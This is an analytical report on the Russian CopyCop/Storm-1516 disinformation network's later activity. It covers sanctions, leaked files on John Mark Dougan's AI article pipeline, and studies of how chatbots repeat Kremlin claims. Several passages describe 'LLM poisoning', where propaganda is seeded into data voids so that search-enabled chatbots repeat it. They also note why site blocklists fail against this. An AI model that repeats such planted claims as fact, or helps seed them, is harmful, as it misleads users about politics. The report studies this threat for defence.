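The case is therefore good evidence that open weights weaken a provider's ability to cut off a determined user, though it does little to show that open weights made CopyCop's propaganda more effective. Restrictions on future models would not affect copies already in circulation, and the compressed 8B version of Dolphin is just a 4.7-gigabyte file.

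## What later evidence showed, October 2025 to December 2026

### Sanctions and recommendations

In December 2025, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over Moscow's attempt to interfere in that year's federal election. The German newsroom CORRECTIV had exposed the attempt in January, so Recorded Future's report probably did not prompt the summons. On 15 December the EU sanctioned Dougan for receiving Russian support and instructions to influence elections, according to Faktenfackel's *Wie John Mark Dougan Fakes für Russland verbreitet* (2026), an entry in a German directory of fact-checks. The US Treasury's sanctions a year earlier had not named him.

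EU sanctions of this kind freeze a person's assets in the EU, ban them from traveling there and forbid European companies to provide them with funds or economic resources. Dougan lives in Moscow and had little money, so the freeze and the travel ban probably had little effect on him. The ban on supplying him may give European web hosts and registrars a reason to turn him away, but only if they know he is the customer. Recorded Future found that the operators had registered French sites through at least 43 throwaway email accounts.

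The September report mainly recommended that governments, journalists and researchers keep exposing such networks publicly. Three of its six recommendations also point to Recorded Future's own products, and the company's later blog post on CopyCop recommends domain monitoring and content verification. That advice may still be sound, since a newspaper needs to know when someone registers a copy of its site. But Recorded Future sells protection against such threats, so it has an interest in describing them as large and growing. Exposure also has a mixed record against CopyCop, whose operators responded to the first report on the network with a new batch of sites within days.

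### Campaigns after the report

Storm-1516 stayed active. In November 2025 Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau announced an investigation into the embezzlement of $100 million. The operators quickly made a video in the bureau's style claiming that investigators had found $14 million in cash and foreign passports for Zelensky in the office of his former chief of staff. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) reports that the video drew 4 million views across 4,300 posts, including 1.8 million in one day from a single post on X. One account with many followers can evidently do more to spread a planted story than dozens of little-read websites.

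The operators also impersonated real outlets more often, as they had done with France Télévisions. Euromaidan Press reports that NewsGuard had found them copying the branding of nine outlets since April 2025, including The Sun, the Kyiv Independent and the investigative group Bellingcat. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* later reported an 850 percent rise in such impersonation in one year, but that figure covers Russian operations in general.

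In 2026 the campaign tried to inflame voters before the German state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, according to Hock. So it was still active in Germany despite the sanctions and the diplomatic protest.

Moldova voted on 28 September 2025, eleven days after the report came out, and President Sandu's party kept its majority. The result alone does not show how the stories about her affected the vote. They may have cost her party some votes without changing the outcome, or helped it by making Russian interference a campaign issue.

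Storm-1516 is also hard to separate from other Russian campaigns. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions, include an apparent plan to influence Armenia's parliamentary election, according to *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. Prime Minister Pashinyan therefore faced at least two Russian operations, and the election result could not show what either had achieved. In Alberta, the fake separatist site appeared alongside a real independence movement, so the site's influence is at least as hard to isolate.

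### The hacked files

On 10 November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. CORRECTIV and The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, had seen the data in advance. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard 2026) describes a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop that includes messages from several chat services, emails, documents, photos, browser data and a simulation of the program he built to mass-produce articles with AI.

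CORRECTIV got access through an anonymous source. Its reporters checked samples and compared them with other data where they could. One person whose email appears in the files confirmed sending it to Dougan. The source said the data was incomplete, and outsiders cannot know what is missing or whether someone left it out on purpose. The simulation can show how the program worked, but the original software and its logs would be stronger evidence of what the program published and when.

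Dougan's response is stronger evidence than the spot checks that the leak is genuine. According to Wannenmacher's *Dougan-Leak* (2026), an article for the fact-checking site Mimikama, he confirmed to NewsGuard that it was. He had denied the Post's documents, and he had no obvious reason to help NewsGuard, since CopyCop's operators had registered a site called "News Guard Parody" in March 2025 to mock it. His general confirmation does not establish that every file is authentic, but it makes wholesale forgery unlikely.

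According to the files, Dougan's work for the CGE dates back to 2021, a year before the payments the Post reported. He was then getting by as an IT consultant, and the center wanted him to look after the website and video streams of a planned foundation. He joined Korovin's team, which met every few weeks at an office in central Moscow.

Yury Khoroshenky, whom CORRECTIV calls Khoroshevsky, was one of Dougan's main contacts. In May 2022 he asked Dougan to post two links on his Telegram channel. Both promoted the false story that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia were part of a weapons program. Lyndell reports that Dougan complied at once. In 2022 and 2023 Khoroshenky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites.

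Dougan does not seem to have become rich from this. In July 2022 he had to show a bank balance of 165,000 rubles, just under $2,000, to get a residence permit, and a friend sent him part of the money. By 2026 he was complaining about his earnings, quarreling with his superiors and threatening to move to Belarus. In March, after Russia's communications regulator began blocking Telegram, he wrote that he was nearly ready to call on citizens to rise up against censorship. Korovin replied that it was not worth moving to Russia "just to end up in prison".

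Lyndell describes Dougan as by then largely forgotten and a burden to the security officials he was still trying to work for. Yet Storm-1516 was still running campaigns in 2026. Recorded Future treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as the same thing, but the operation may depend on Dougan less than that implies.

### Which claims the files confirm

The files strongly support Recorded Future's judgment that Dougan ran fake news sites with the CGE's backing. They also support the link to the GRU, although the payment records that connect the sites to Khoroshenky do not establish who employed him. Hock cites earlier media reports for his membership in GRU Unit 29155, while Lyndell states it as fact.

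The payment records come from 2022 and 2023, before Llama 3 came out and Dougan's server started up, so they cannot by themselves show who paid for the machines that ran the models in 2025. The evidence that GRU money paid for those machines is still the Post's documents and the Treasury's statement.

Dougan's program confirms that he used AI to mass-produce articles. It put thousands of them on more than 40 sites, including supposed American local papers and sites in other languages. It instructed the model to rewrite the news from a pro-Russian perspective, which matches the stray instructions researchers had been finding on the sites since 2024.

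But 40 sites is far fewer than Recorded Future's count of 200, so the program does not confirm that count. The simulation may represent only one stage of the program's use, or the operators may have filled other sites in another way.

In a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, Dougan mentioned 43,000 articles a month. Wannenmacher, who relies on NewsGuard's account of the files, stresses that this is Dougan's own number. Dougan has boasted before, including by claiming to be Guccifer 2.0, the hacker persona that published stolen Democratic Party documents in 2016. Still, the figure is plausible, since spread over 40 sites it comes to about 36 articles per site per day, and DCWeekly averaged about 95 a day in 2023.

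NewsGuard also found that Dougan had used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He asked the chatbots for help with drafting, and Claude suggested wording that would sound natural to French speakers for a planned European site about free speech. These findings don't show which model rewrote the articles. Many Qwen models are open-weight, so Dougan could have run one himself or used Qwen through an ordinary chat service. Recorded Future's identification of two Llama 3 copies remains unconfirmed.

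Dougan's use of Claude complicates Recorded Future's finding that CopyCop generated its content with self-hosted models "rather than relying on Western AI service providers". If these conversations came after the move to the private server, Dougan was still using a Western service for some of the work. The report's advice that AI companies watch for foreign influence operations would then have been of some use even against this network, because Anthropic could have seen what he asked Claude.

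Another file contains a request for Russian news archives to use in adapting a language model. This matches Dougan's remark about TASS at the Moscow roundtable. According to CORRECTIV, it is unclear whether he ever sent the request, so the file is evidence that he planned to adapt a model, but not that he did.

### Plans to reach chatbots

Recorded Future had warned that CopyCop's articles could reach people through chatbots, a tactic known as LLM poisoning. The files include an undated document by Dougan that describes part of the method. He expected a steady supply of rewritten articles to push his sites up in search results, where AI systems could also find them. He wanted to make it seem that far more Americans shared his views than really did.

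This is good evidence of intent but not of success. Wannenmacher says the leak does not prove that Dougan changed any well-known chatbot.

The Social Design Agency, another Russian group, had similar ideas. In leaked plans that Bloomberg reviewed, it proposed Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and sham think tanks to shape how people understand politics and how chatbots describe it. In one document about Germany, the agency said it had already created some 200,000 web pages. It planned to edit 100 articles a month and use them for "training" six AI platforms, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. The plan doesn't show that the agency had access to the platforms' training systems, so "training" probably meant exposing chatbots to the edited text and hoping they would repeat it.

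Portal Kombat, also known as the Pravda network, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation (cited in Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). That is about 300,000 a month, seven times the output Dougan claimed. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with false stories from the network and found that they repeated the stories 33 percent of the time. It concluded that the network was distorting how language models process news.

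### Deliberate seeding or a lack of other sources?

QOSHE's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, a repost of an Al Jazeera column, questions whether the results show that Russia is manipulating the models. The alternative explanation is that chatbots search for topics on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, called data voids, and find the propaganda because there is little else to find.

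The two explanations are compatible, since someone can deliberately publish into a void. But if volume alone is enough, chatbots should repeat Russian claims even where good reporting exists. If voids are the main cause, chatbots should repeat them mostly on obscure subjects and newly invented stories.

In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit, published a test of the obscure cases. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. The researchers looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered, and built questions from them. They then classified 128 answers from each model:

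| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Share of those that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Presented as true, as a share of all 128 answers (calculated) | 20% | 34% |

The headline figure of about 70 percent includes answers in which the model warned the reader. When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense. It added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation. That is a reasonable answer. The last row of the table is a better measure of the harm, and the two models still differ greatly on it.

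Mistral was also inconsistent. When the researchers asked it the Volnoye question eight times, some answers presented the capture as fact, while another reported no evidence for it. If the researchers asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, so a few unusual questions could change the percentages a lot.

GDI chose its topics because they had little coverage, so its results do not show how often chatbots repeat Russian claims in ordinary use. A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard gives some idea of how they handle better-known falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. If the stories came from NewsGuard's collection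 of false claims, the chatbots could probably find a published correction for each.

Together, the two tests favor the data-void explanation, but the comparison is only suggestive because they used different models, questions and scoring. A proper test would ask the same models about both well-covered and poorly covered claims.

GDI also tried a remedy, giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Without the list, those sites turned up in 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it in only one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34), and the sample was too small to show a difference. Perhaps the claims had already spread to sites that were not on the list, or the wording of the questions encouraged agreement. Either would weaken a defense based on lists of known CopyCop addresses, which the operators can replace in a day.

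Chatbots can find Russian propaganda without covert sites. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). In GDI's test, Claude read TASS, RT or Sputnik directly. CopyCop could disguise the propaganda's origin, because readers get no warning when a chatbot cites an invented American newspaper instead of TASS.

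### Tests of CopyCop's own stories

Only one of these studies isolates material from Dougan's network, and it is from June 2024. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about 19 of the network's false stories. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that, of 570 answers, the chatbots repeated the false claim outright in 152 and with a disclaimer in 29, a total of 32 percent. They debunked it in 245 and declined to answer in 144.

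Some chatbots treated sites such as the Boston Times and the Flagstaff Post as real newspapers. But the audit tested stories that had also spread on social media, so a chatbot could have picked one up without drawing on a CopyCop site. The models it tested are also more than two years old. None of the later studies tests whether chatbots cite the sites that Recorded Future found in 2025.

The network's planted stories seem more likely to mislead chatbots than the rewritten news that makes up most of its output. For rewritten news, a chatbot can usually find the original report or a better one. But when a planted story first appears, nobody else has written about it. For the first hours or days, until a fact-checker or the person it accuses responds, the only sources a chatbot can find may be the operators' own.
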